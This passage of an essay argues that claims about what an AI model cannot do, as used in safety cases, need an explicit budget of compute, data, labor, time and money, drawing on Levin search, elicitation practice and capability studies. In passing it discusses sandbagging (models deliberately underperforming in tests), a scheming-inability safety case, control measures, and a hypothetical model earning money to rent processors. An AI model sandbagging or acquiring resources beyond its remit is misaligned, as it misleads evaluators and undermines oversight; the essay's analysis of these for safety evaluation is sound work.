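# Defining an AI model's capability by what it could build within a resource budget

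## What it means to say that a model cannot do something

Before releasing an AI model, developers test its capabilities, meaning the tasks it can do. When a task is dangerous, they hope to find that the model cannot do it, so that nobody can use the model for it. But a negative result often describes only what the model did by itself during the test. A model that fails at a task may still write a program that succeeds, or train a second model that does, and for many purposes the outcome is the same. One way to account for this is to define a model's capability by what it could build within a budget, which limits the compute (processing power), data, labor, elapsed time, access and money that the whole effort may use. A model's *direct capability* is what it can do itself with its given tools, without first building a new tool or model. Its *constructive capability* is what it can get done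 when it may also build software or train models within a stated budget.

Classifying the rows of a table is a harmless example. Some rows have a label, and the task is to predict the missing labels from the numbers in the other columns. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave this task to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, with the whole table in one message, a single reply and no tools. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is the result of always guessing the most common class and 1 is the best result among eight standard classifiers (small models that learn to sort rows from labelled examples). Claude averaged about 0.42 over eleven small datasets. When they recombined the columns to make tables of different widths, Claude's accuracy fell as the tables grew wider, and from about sixteen columns on it did no better than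 guessing on most datasets. The standard classifiers all held steady or improved.

A few lines of Python will train one of those old classifiers on a laptop in seconds, and current language models routinely write such code. Garnelo and Czarnecki deliberately kept code out of their experiment because they wanted to measure the model and not the software around it, so they give no figure for Claude with a Python interpreter. Related evidence suggests that the difference would be large. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), two other models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, did far better at machine-learning engineering when they could handle files and run code themselves than when they could only answer a prompt with a script. Someone who pastes a table with thirty columns into a chat window with no tools will probably conclude that Claude cannot classify it, even though the same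 model in a programming environment would very probably produce good labels within a few minutes.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a model plays games with how well programs written by the same model play them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, earned an average reward of 0.673 on sixteen one-player text games when it chose the moves itself. It then wrote a Python program for each game, and the programs averaged 0.870 without further help from the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 0.844 at its high reasoning setting. Before the scored matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash had revised its programs over about 89 rounds on average, using feedback from the game. It had no such practice when it played directly, so the 0.870 should be reported along with this difference.

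Letting a model build something does not always improve its performance. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) compared a language model that answered directly with one that wrote and ran code to fit its own prediction rule. The task was to predict how much guaranteed money people would accept in place of a gamble. The code-writing version could imitate a much wider range of simulated rules, but the two predicted people's real answers about equally well.

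### Inability claims and safety cases

An *inability claim* is a claim, within a safety argument, that a model cannot do some harmful task. The argument is usually a safety case. Following older engineering practice, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument for the safety of an AI system. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures such as monitoring would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much stronger systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The researchers expected developers to rely on inability first and to move to the other arguments as systems grew more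 capable.

On paper, the claim that a model cannot do something is demanding. For Clymer and colleagues, it must hold in any setting the system could realistically be in, including an unmonitored server with substantial computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case in which the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. An example claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is that the system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Read literally, that claim has no limit and would cover a modification on which a large laboratory had spent ten years.

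### The AI Security Institute's template

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* observes that anyone who runs capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, usually without writing it down. It summarises *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which attempts to write out the full argument for cyberattacks. The institute thinks the same structure should work for other harms.

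The argument starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk of a particular kind, and breaks it down into claims that tests can support. The developer first lists threat models. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what resources. Goemans and colleagues prefer the term "risk model" and build each one from an actor, a method and a target. They advise developers to cover at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a system that cannot raise a complete beginner to the level of an apprentice is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. The developer then picks proxy tasks, which testers can run and grade, and on which a good score correlates with skill at the real task. Each set of tasks has a threshold, ideally based on trials of how people at different skill levels score without the system. The testers then run the tasks on the system.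 A low score counts as evidence of inability only when accompanied by an argument that the testers drew out the system's full ability.

*Elicitation* is bringing out the best performance a model can give, by prompting, tools, extra compute or fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which changes its parameters. Elicitation can fall short because the testers do too little, or because the model underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging"). Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely for the models of 2024. How much the testers must do depends on the actor in the threat model. Limited effort may be enough for an unskilled actor, but for a sophisticated one the testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small.

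Goemans and colleagues also want some tests to cover agents. Lou and colleagues define an *agent* as a language model together with the software, or harness, that connects it to its task. A person with technical skill could build an agent around a system and get more from it than by chatting with it. The safety case also depends on how a model is released. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it offline once copies exist, so the safety case has to cover a longer period.

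The table example shows where such an argument can fail. Suppose the claim is that Claude cannot help a clerk without statistical training sort customer records as well as an analyst would. The eleven datasets serve as proxy tasks, an analyst's typical score is the threshold, and the test is one message without tools. Suppose also that Claude's score of 0.42 is well below the threshold and the measurement is accurate. The conclusion is still false if the clerk's copy of Claude can run Python and would use it for this task. The argument assumes that test conditions represent conditions in the world, which Goemans and colleagues treat as a separate claim that needs its own support. A test can measure what the model achieves with programs it writes for itself only if the model has the tools, time and compute to write and run them.

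Even thorough elicitation can underestimate what a model can do. A state may have better training data than the testers, and people who find a better way to use a model may keep it secret. Goemans and colleagues address both problems by setting thresholds low enough that some improvement after release does no harm. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in the whole argument should fall as test scores approach the threshold.

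### When a model has a capability

The template assumes that readers know what "the model" is and what it means for the model to be able to do something, but published cases leave this open. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or also the scaffolding, long-term memory and tools around it.

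In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply the philosophy of ability to this problem. They begin with what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. Requiring reliability rules out flukes, such as a program that outputs random words and occasionally gives the right answer to a sum. But reliable success can also be misleading. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

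Harding and Sharadin therefore define ability with a conditional. A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was "trying" to do the task. "Trying" is shorthand and implies no will or intention. They offer a behavioural test for it. If the task is to add two numbers, the output should change when one of the numbers changes and stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. A model instructed to answer 57 will still answer 57 when the numbers change, so its answer is no evidence that it can add.

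Garnelo and Czarnecki found a coincidence of this kind when they removed every labelled row of one class from the table. Nothing in the prompt could then reveal that class's label, but Claude still recovered the original labels of two well-known datasets almost perfectly because it had memorised them. They dropped such datasets from their main analysis. Without this check, Claude's skill would have looked greater than it was.

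A claim that a model cannot do something must also take into account whether the model tried. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves most of its abilities in place and makes it try less often. If so, a refusal is poor evidence of inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* nevertheless puts refusals, which come from safety training, alongside the claim that a system is incapable however anyone modifies it. Refusals cannot support that claim, because further fine-tuning can undo them.

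One favourable set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, an evaluator has to rule out every set of conditions and can only ever try some. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what B contains. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters and treat everything else as background, including the prompt, the procedure for sampling answers, the scaffolding, and any outside system that runs the code the model writes. The background also includes time. In their running example, a man called Kevin tells Ming vases from forgeries, and an examiner has to decide how good the light is, whether Kevin may pick a vase up, and how long he gets to look at it. Compute is part of the background through the sampling procedure, since drawing many answers and keeping the most common one takes more compute than drawing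 one. Fudenberg and colleagues explicitly include a computation budget, along with the model version and the prompt, when they specify a prediction procedure built on a language model.

Under the definition as it stands, Claude can almost certainly classify the thirty-column table, because it would do so under some conditions, such as having an interpreter and a minute of processor time. Without the interpreter, the evidence suggests that it can't. Harding and Sharadin's account allows both answers, because an evaluator who cares about one particular deployment may hold some conditions fixed and vary only the others. In their example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce the forbidden text but lacks the ability in that deployment. An inability claim has to hold with the filter off, since Goemans and colleagues define inability as lacking the capability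 "even absent any safeguards". The claim must still specify the tools, compute and time available, or it would have to hold for any amount of them.

One might object that when Claude trains a classifier, the classifier does the sorting and Claude does not. The objection has some merit, since Harding and Sharadin count even a fine-tuned copy of a model as a new model, and a small classifier with its own parameters is certainly one too. Whether it matters depends on what counts as success. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), three frontier models played Connect Four against a standard search program, and none of them won any of its ten games. A model that wrote a search program and copied its moves in a match between players would be cheating, or at least playing a different game. But no such rule stops a clerk who needs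 labels for customer records, or someone who wants to do harm, from using a program the model built.

Harding and Sharadin also mention an amendment that suits the clerk's case, although they raise it for another purpose. Some people can dance but flail when they try to, so philosophers have proposed a looser condition, under which a person can do something if trying some action open to them would typically bring it about. When Claude has an interpreter, writing and running a training script is an action open to it, and the result is sorted rows.

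### Having an ability and being able to acquire it

Philosophers have long distinguished having an ability from being able to acquire it. In the second book of *De Anima*, Aristotle compares a person who has never studied grammar with one who has. Both potentially know grammar. The untaught person does so only because humans can learn it, and must first change by being taught. The trained person only has to start using that knowledge, if nothing prevents it. Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality* (2015) develops a general version of this idea, called iterated potentiality, in which a thing may have the potential to acquire a further potential, which may lead to another.

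Fine-tuning resembles the pupil's case, since the model itself changes and can then do something it could not do before. Building a tool fits the comparison less well. Claude can already write a training script, but it lacks the ability to sort wide tables, and it still lacks it after the script has run, because the new ability belongs to the classifier the script trains. Similarly, a woman who knows no Greek could build a translation machine and send letters in Greek without learning any of the language.

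It matters in practice whether an ability ends up in the model or in a tool the model builds. The game programs in *AutoHarness* play without the model that wrote them, at almost no cost per game, and anyone with a copy could run them without access to Gemini. A tool can also help to make the next one. For example, a model might write a program that gathers data, train a classifier on the data, and use the classifier to pick examples for training a better one. Each step takes some compute, time and access, but the idea of an iterated ability doesn't itself limit the number of steps. If two clerks don't know Greek, but one has a good dictionary and a free afternoon while the other would need four years at a university, an employer who wants a letter in Greek by Friday needs to know about that difference.

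## Why a definition without resource limits fails

Suppose the employer who wants a letter in Greek drops the Friday deadline and sets no other limit. Both clerks can now produce the letter, and so can almost anyone else. Similarly, if constructive capability allows a model unlimited steps, compute and time, almost every system that can program has the same capabilities, however good or bad it is at the tasks themselves.

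The argument goes like this:

1. A task is computable if some program produces a correct output for it.
2. Every program is a finite string of bits, so a system can list all programs, starting with the shortest.
3. With unlimited compute, the system can run every program on the list.
4. If the system can recognise a correct output, it can stop when one appears.
5. So the system will eventually do any computable task whose success it can check.

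A school timetable must not give any teacher or room two classes at once. Checking a finished timetable for clashes is easy, so a system that tries every program will eventually run one that prints a valid timetable, and the check will identify it. This search requires no knowledge of timetables. Under a definition without resource limits, a weak model and a strong one can therefore do the same set of tasks, and a developer who says that a model cannot do some computable, checkable task is wrong whatever the tests found.

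In step 3, the system has to run the programs side by side, because some never stop and it would get stuck if it ran them one after another. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple schedule by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The first program gets every second step of the computer, the second gets every second step of what remains, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

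A language model with a Python interpreter can write such a search in a few dozen lines. In principle, it does not need the interpreter. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The model reads a text from the front and adds its output to the end, so the text serves as its memory. They reduced the machine's behaviour to 2,027 rules, and the model applied every rule correctly with a single system prompt. The result assumes that the model always picks its most probable output and can write forever, though no deployed model can write forever.

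### Universal search

In the early 1970s Leonid Levin found a way of sharing out time among programs that is close to the best possible for every checkable problem at once. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) introduces the idea with two methods for solving the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at once and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as the faster one alone. Levin's search does this with all programs. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, so a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks it and discards it if it is wrong. If p solves the problem, the search takes at most

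2^l(p) × (the time p takes to run + the time to check its output).

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including ones nobody has thought of. If a twenty-bit program needs one second to run and check, the search finds a solution within about twelve days. For a thirty-bit program that also needs one second, the search could take up to 34 years.

Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in another of Levin's results. Levin published both results in 1973.

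Levin's search is only useful if checking is fast. Hutter's example of a problem where it isn't is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), since he knew of no check that was faster than the best multiplication methods. His own algorithm uses proofs in place of checks. It spends a tenth of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for any that show that some program p solves the problem within a time limit t_p(x) on input x. It spends another tenth computing these limits, and the rest running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

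5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (the time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p do not depend on the input. If the limit is quick to compute, only the factor of 5 matters for large enough inputs. So even a very weak system that could copy out Hutter's algorithm would eventually multiply matrices almost as fast as the best provable method allows. The catch is c_p, which covers the search through the proofs and more than doubles with each extra bit in the proof of p. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character sentence, the formula gives a c_p of more than 10^302 steps.

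### How long the search would take

These guarantees mean little in practice. For example, a search through all programs of 300 bits would have to try 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. A very large supercomputer does about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. Even if it could try one program per operation, the search would take 2 × 10^72 seconds, or about 10^65 years, compared with a little over 10^10 years for the age of the universe.

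Three hundred bits is about 37 characters of text, shorter than many lines of Python. A faster computer hardly helps, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs. A machine a million times faster could try programs 20 bits longer in the same time, which is two or three more characters. In a year, the original machine could try every 84-bit program, or about ten characters of text.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that differences of this size matter in principle as well as in practice. A computation that takes 10^(10^10) seconds differs in kind from one that takes 10 seconds, whereas the difference between 10 seconds and 20 may only concern engineers. According to Aaronson, computer scientists came to see from the 1960s on that almost every problem people want to solve is computable. Because knowing that a problem is computable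 is therefore not very informative, they began to study how the time and memory it needs grow with its size. Similarly, nearly every task that worries a developer is possible for some program, so a developer who claims that a model is unable to do a task needs to know how hard that program is to find.

An answer that is quick to check may still be slow to find. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and Aaronson thinks it reasonable to assume that the answer is no. A model that can spot a clash in a timetable may still have no practical way to find a timetable without clashes.

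### Direct and indirect reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about much stronger systems in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, summarises the argument. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The three are good at different things, so their *direct reach* differs. But each could eventually create the other two and do the same tasks through them, so their *indirect reach* is the same. This distinction closely resembles the one between direct and constructive capability.

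Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Bostrom's claim that each form "could, over time, develop the technology necessary to create any of the others" and finds it odd. He argues that processors have become enormously faster, but that speed alone did not make AI better. The improvements came from better theories and algorithms, and from larger capacity, which allowed computations that people had only imagined before. This is a fair warning against assuming that a faster system will automatically become cleverer, but it does not refute Bostrom, because his fast mind would have time to work out better theories and algorithms itself.

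Bostrom's claim gives much less support when the system is weaker. A superintelligence by definition far outperforms the best human minds in many fields, so it could plausibly design another kind of mind. A weak system may have no better method than trying everything. Readers discussed this under *Superintelligence 5*, starting from a note in the book that humans can carry out the steps of any Turing machine by hand and so can solve every computable problem, very slowly. One reader replied that somebody still has to find the right algorithm, since a monkey that wants bananas and has an unimaginably fast computer has no idea how to make the computer get them.

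Another reader objected that people make too many mistakes to simulate a computer. Someone who gets one step in twenty wrong has less than a 1% chance of doing 100 steps correctly. A third reader answered that people could organise the work to tolerate such errors, for instance by repeating steps. Unlimited time allows for any amount of repetition, but somebody still has to organise it.

*Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) defines terms for describing how far a weak system can be improved. The goal is to turn a system into a better one by using it many times, along with any other available tools. For example, a system may be unable to say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but know how much of each dissolves in a litre. Someone can then ask it for both figures and compare them. A stronger system is *reachable* from a weaker one if a chain of such improvements leads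 from the weaker to the stronger. An *obstruction* is a division of systems into a lower and a higher group such that no improvement can take a system from the lower group to the higher.

Bostrom claims that every kind of superintelligence could build every other kind. Whether weaker systems can do the same depends on their tools and abilities. A language model with an interpreter and unlimited compute only has to write the search program correctly once, because the computer then runs it without the model's mistakes. A model may be unable to build some systems if it can't write the program, or if it has to carry out each step itself and makes errors it can't correct.

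### Buying the answer

Limiting only compute would not solve the problem. Suppose a model has an ordinary laptop and unlimited money. If it cannot make the timetable, it can hire someone who makes timetables for a living. To classify customer records, it can pay a statistician or buy a company that does the work. With unlimited access, it can also download a finished program or copy the answer from a computer that already holds it. The model needs hardly any skill for this, and a simple script that forwards every request to a well-paid expert would do about as well.

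Christiano's framework includes the extreme case of a system that returns no output for any input. This system is easy to improve because the people improving it are allowed to ignore it and do the work themselves. Christiano allows this because he wants to see how much people can build from nothing. But if a definition of capability allowed it, a useless model would count as capable of everything its helpers can do.

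This second collapse matters more in practice than the first, because nobody will ever search all 300-bit programs, but a user with enough money can have a letter translated into Greek the same day. Buying also makes possible tasks that no search through programs can do, such as running an experiment, since the model can pay a laboratory to do it. The model can immediately buy only what somebody already knows how to make, but with unlimited time it could pay for the research as well.

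### Tasks the argument does not cover

Some tasks are uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve them even with unlimited compute. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true, and in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that none exists. But a small change to a task can make it computable. Aaronson discusses a version of Hilbert's problem from Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann, in which the task is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can do this by trying every string up to that length, although for n = 1,000 the stars would burn out before it finished. Most practical tasks also limit the size of the answer, so a developer can't count on dangerous tasks being uncomputable.

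Some tasks have no reliable check, so a system searching through programs that mostly produce rubbish cannot tell when it has succeeded. A person could judge each output, but the search would then need a human judgement for every program that printed something. Hutter says his own theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Christiano imagines a group of people who have never learned calculus and must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. Going through every possible text would not help them, because none of them could recognise a good one.

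Classifying the rows of a table falls in between. A system can test a classifier on the rows that have labels, but many programs will label those rows correctly and the others incorrectly, for instance by storing the known labels and guessing the rest. The usual remedy is to prefer simple rules. Levin cites Ray Solomonoff's principle that the likelihood of a rule that fits the known data falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. A search that favours short programs follows this principle, so its answer is a reasonable guess, though it may still be wrong.

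Computation alone also cannot reveal facts that require an experiment. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* points out that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to see how patients respond to a drug. In Christiano's abstract version, a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a string's value is to read the string to that person at one bit per second. Learning the value of a million-bit string therefore takes at least eleven and a half days, however fast the computer is. Unlimited time would remove this limit if the person remained alive and willing to answer.

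Finally, the argument does not apply to systems that cannot write a search program or keep one running. A small text classifier cannot write or run programs. A chatbot without tools may be universal in the sense of Schuurmans and colleagues, but if it stops after a few thousand words, it won't get far through the list. The argument still applies when a developer's model writes good code and its users have computers to run it.

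### Ranking tasks by cost

One could keep the unlimited definition and rank tasks by the resources the system would need to do them. Levin's search provides such a ranking. For each program that produces a solution, Levin adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of the time needed to run it and check the result. The solution's score is the smallest of these totals. The search tries solutions in order of score, and in time 2^k it tries all those with scores up to k. The ranking also applies to single problems, so one can ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem rather than proofs in general.

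A definition without resource limits ignores how well a system ranks candidate programs, which affects how long it takes to find one that works. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Levin's search, which assigns each program p a probability P(p) and gives likelier programs more time. Finding p this way takes about 1/P(p) times as long as running it. For a 300-bit program in a blind search, that factor is about 10^90. A language model might write the same program correctly once in about a hundred attempts. With unlimited compute, both systems can do the task, but only the language model is practical to use.

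Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* made Levin's search practical in much the same way. It gave short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions suited to the problem, which greatly reduced the slowdown. Levin suspects that the human brain has a good coding of this kind built in, because it can prove Fermat's Last Theorem even though it evolved for jumping about in trees.

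But a ranking does not establish what a model cannot do. If a task would take a model 10^65 years, the developer can call it impossible because nobody has that long. If it would take three weeks on a rented cluster, whether it is impossible depends on who might rent one. To claim inability, the developer has to choose a point in the ranking and say that the people in the threat model cannot go beyond it, and that point is a budget. Clymer and colleagues also set a budget, though without a figure, when they ask that an inability claim hold on a server with substantial computing power.

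The ranking also needs a rule for which resources count. Levin's ranking counts the length of a program and its running time, but not the statistician's fee or the years a drug trial takes. A task that needs a month of computing and one that needs a month of expert labour can swap places in the ranking when the price of compute falls.

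## Writing a definition with a budget in it

A developer who names a budget has settled only part of an inability claim. Readers also need to know what counts as doing the task, how often the model has to succeed, and what it may take from the internet for free. A single expression can hold all of this:

C(M, b, S, p) is the set of tasks that model M can get done with probability at least p, starting from the public stock S and using no more than the budget b.

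The *public stock* consists of the open-weight models, datasets, code and services that anyone can obtain on a stated date. The claim that M cannot do a task means that the task lies outside the set of tasks that defines M's capability. This may be true for one choice of b, S and p and false for another.

Many definitions of capability leave out the budget. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), for example, defines a model as having a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and small changes of wording make no difference. A capability the model lacks by this test is either latent, meaning that better prompting or steering would bring it out, or absent, meaning that the model would need training. But an absent capability might take ten training examples to acquire or ten thousand, and that difference matters a great deal for a safety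 claim.

### The task and its success test

A task is an instruction and a test of success, and evaluators should fix both before the model starts. "Sort these customer records" is too vague because it doesn't define success. "Predict the 2,000 missing labels in this table and get at least 90% of them right" is a task. Raising the threshold to 99% makes it a different task, which may need a much larger budget.

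Evaluators need not be able to do the task themselves. Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, calls a task checkable if evaluators are in a position to know that the model has performed it. The evaluators may be a large group that spends a lot of time and money and uses other AI systems to help. The resources they use to check only the final result don't count toward b, but if the model can use the check to choose among its own attempts, the checking is part of the work and does count.

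*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps these two uses of a check separate. In its programming problems, a model could try out its programs on public examples, while hidden tests decided the grade.

A strict test can also hide an ability. One reader of Carlsmith's post imagines a model that has to take over a computer and turn its whole screen green, but misses a single pixel. The model fails the test even though it can clearly take over the computer. A test used to support a claim of inability should therefore count near misses as passes.

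### The probability of success

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a limit on computation. Below a threshold ε, close to zero, success is practically impossible, and above a higher threshold δ it is reliable. Many tasks fall in between, and there the result depends on how often someone can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

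1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, it takes 69 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success, 230 to reach 90% and 459 to reach 99%. So when somebody can recognise a success and discard the failures, more attempts can make an unreliable model reliable, and how reliable it becomes depends on how many attempts the budget allows. A school, for example, needs only one valid timetable, however many bad ones the model produces first.

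Other tasks do not allow repeated attempts because a mistake, such as sending a customer a wrong email, cannot be undone. Yang and colleagues faced this problem in tasks where a model operates apps or a command line, because its actions permanently change the environment. They let the model compare several plans but carry out only one. For such tasks, p must be the chance that the first real attempt succeeds. Repetition also fails when the attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads the question once will probably misread it on all 230 attempts.

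### The budget and the public stock

The budget b is a list with one entry for each resource. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018) belongs to a branch of computer science concerned with whether agents have "a strategy of cost at most b" for reaching a goal. In its notation, one budget is at most as large as another only if none of its entries is larger than the corresponding entry in the other. A budget of ten hours of computing and one hour of an expert's time is therefore neither larger nor smaller than a budget of one hour of computing and ten hours of an expert's time, unless someone puts a price on both resources.

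A run that goes over any limit should count as a failure, however good its result. In *BAGEN*, a study of whether AI agents know how much of their resources they are using, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stop runs that exceed a limit on tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models read and write) and score them as failures. For a simulated warehouse, they set separate limits on money, weeks and storage space.

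In C(M, b, S, p), b limits total spending, not the starting balance. The two can differ when an agent gains resources as it works. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) has an example in which an agent starts with three units of a resource, produces two more, and then uses all five in its last action. Under C(M, b, S, p), this agent needs a budget of five. With a partner's help, it can start with none. Similarly, a model could take paid work and rent processors with the earnings. If a developer thinks that a model could earn money, b should include the expected earnings, because otherwise a small opening balance might finance a project of any size.

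Obtaining anything in S uses none of the budget, though running it still uses compute and time. The date matters because methods improve. Another reader of Carlsmith's post imagines evaluators who find that GPT-4 cannot do some task. In 2033 somebody tries again with the same data, similar compute and the methods of that year, and GPT-4 now does the task well. Both results can be correct, because the public stock has changed even though the model and the budget have hardly changed.

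### What follows from the definition

If b is no larger than b′, then C(M, b, S, p) is contained in C(M, b′, S, p), because any plan that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, which doesn't have to be used up. For the same reason, adding something to S never removes a task from the set. Raising p never adds a task to it.

Test scores can fall as the budget grows. Yang and colleagues gave five fairly cheap models 100 programming problems each. With twice the tokens of a single attempt, each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more public examples. Together, the models solved 31 problems that they had failed before and lost none. With four times the tokens, each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best. This gained 18 problems and lost 61, mostly because the judging step often returned no usable answer. The set C cannot shrink as the budget grows,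 because someone with a larger budget can still use the procedure that needs fewer tokens. A model that fails with a large budget may therefore still succeed with a smaller one, so a single failure at the largest budget is weak evidence about smaller budgets.

Direct capability is the special case in which the budget allows nothing for building. Suppose b has separate entries for building tools and for running them. If the building entries are zero, the model has only the tools it was given. The thirty-column table is then very probably outside the set for Claude without an interpreter, but a few thousand tokens for writing code and a minute on a laptop would bring it in. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model is using a tool or building one, such as when it types a one-line calculation into an interpreter. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting results for both a zero building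 allowance and a very small one.

An evaluator can also use the definition in reverse, by fixing a task and looking for a minimal budget that puts it in the set of achievable tasks. When the budget covers several resources, there are usually many minimal budgets, and in each of them, using less of one resource requires more of another.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with money as the only resource. It divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability of success to get the average price of a correct answer, which is infinite if the model never succeeds. It then takes the lowest price among all available models, which cannot rise as new models come out. For hard quantitative problems, this lowest price roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, so a least budget given without a date soon becomes outdated.

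Two details of their method would cause problems in a claim that a model can't do something. First, they include a human expert among the options so that the price is always finite, which brings back the problem of the model that buys its answers. Second, they use an average price, which is not a safe limit. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, the average price of a success is $100, but someone with exactly $100 has only a 63% chance of succeeding and would need $230 for a 90% chance.

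### Who finds the method

The budget b has to cover finding a plan as well as running it. So far a task has counted as possible if some plan within the budget succeeds, which is far too generous if taken literally. There is always a short prompt that contains the finished timetable and asks the model to copy it out. Running that prompt costs less than a cent, and the model succeeds almost every time, but this leaves out the resources needed to find the prompt.

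A definition could require the model to find the method itself. This suits a claim about a model acting alone, but current models manage budgets badly. Lin and colleagues asked five models, at each step of a task, how much more they would need to spend. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that later failed, they mostly still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Stopping as soon as a model called its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, and would have lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A person who stopped hopeless runs and started new ones could probably get more out of the same budget than the model.

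When the model chooses how to use the budget, a larger budget may even shrink the set of things it can build, because the model may pick a worse plan.

The choice of method can matter a great deal even when everything else is the same. Yang and colleagues kept the programs that their five models had written and compared ways of choosing which to submit. Letting the model judge gave 376 correct submissions out of 500. Submitting the program that passed the most public examples gave 453, at lower cost. The maximum possible was 457, because the other sets contained no correct program. The researchers, not the models, chose the public-examples rule, but anyone who has written software would think of it. A test that left the choice to the models would therefore have underestimated what an ordinary programmer could do with them.

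An expert can help with the task itself as well as with the method. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures a model's success on a task when it gets no help, when it gets the correct results of the earlier steps, and when it gets false results. If correct results raise the score a lot, the model was failing mainly at the earlier steps, and a person who could do those steps would make up for the weakness. For example, Claude might fail to work out which columns of a table matter but do well once a statistician has picked them.

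Evaluators often give such help on purpose. METR (2024), a group that tests AI models, wants a score to reflect what a model can do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Post-training is further training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions or do a particular task well. METR reasons that other people may fine-tune or modify a model after the test, especially if it is public or stolen. Even if nobody can modify it, it is hard to predict what the model will be able to do with clever prompts and tools.

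The simplest convention is that the method may come from the model or from anyone whose working time is counted in the budget b. An hour of a statistician's advice then counts as an hour of skilled labor. The labor entry is zero for a claim about a model acting alone, while for a claim about a clerk it includes the clerk's own hours and the hours of any advice the clerk could get.

### Building once and using many times

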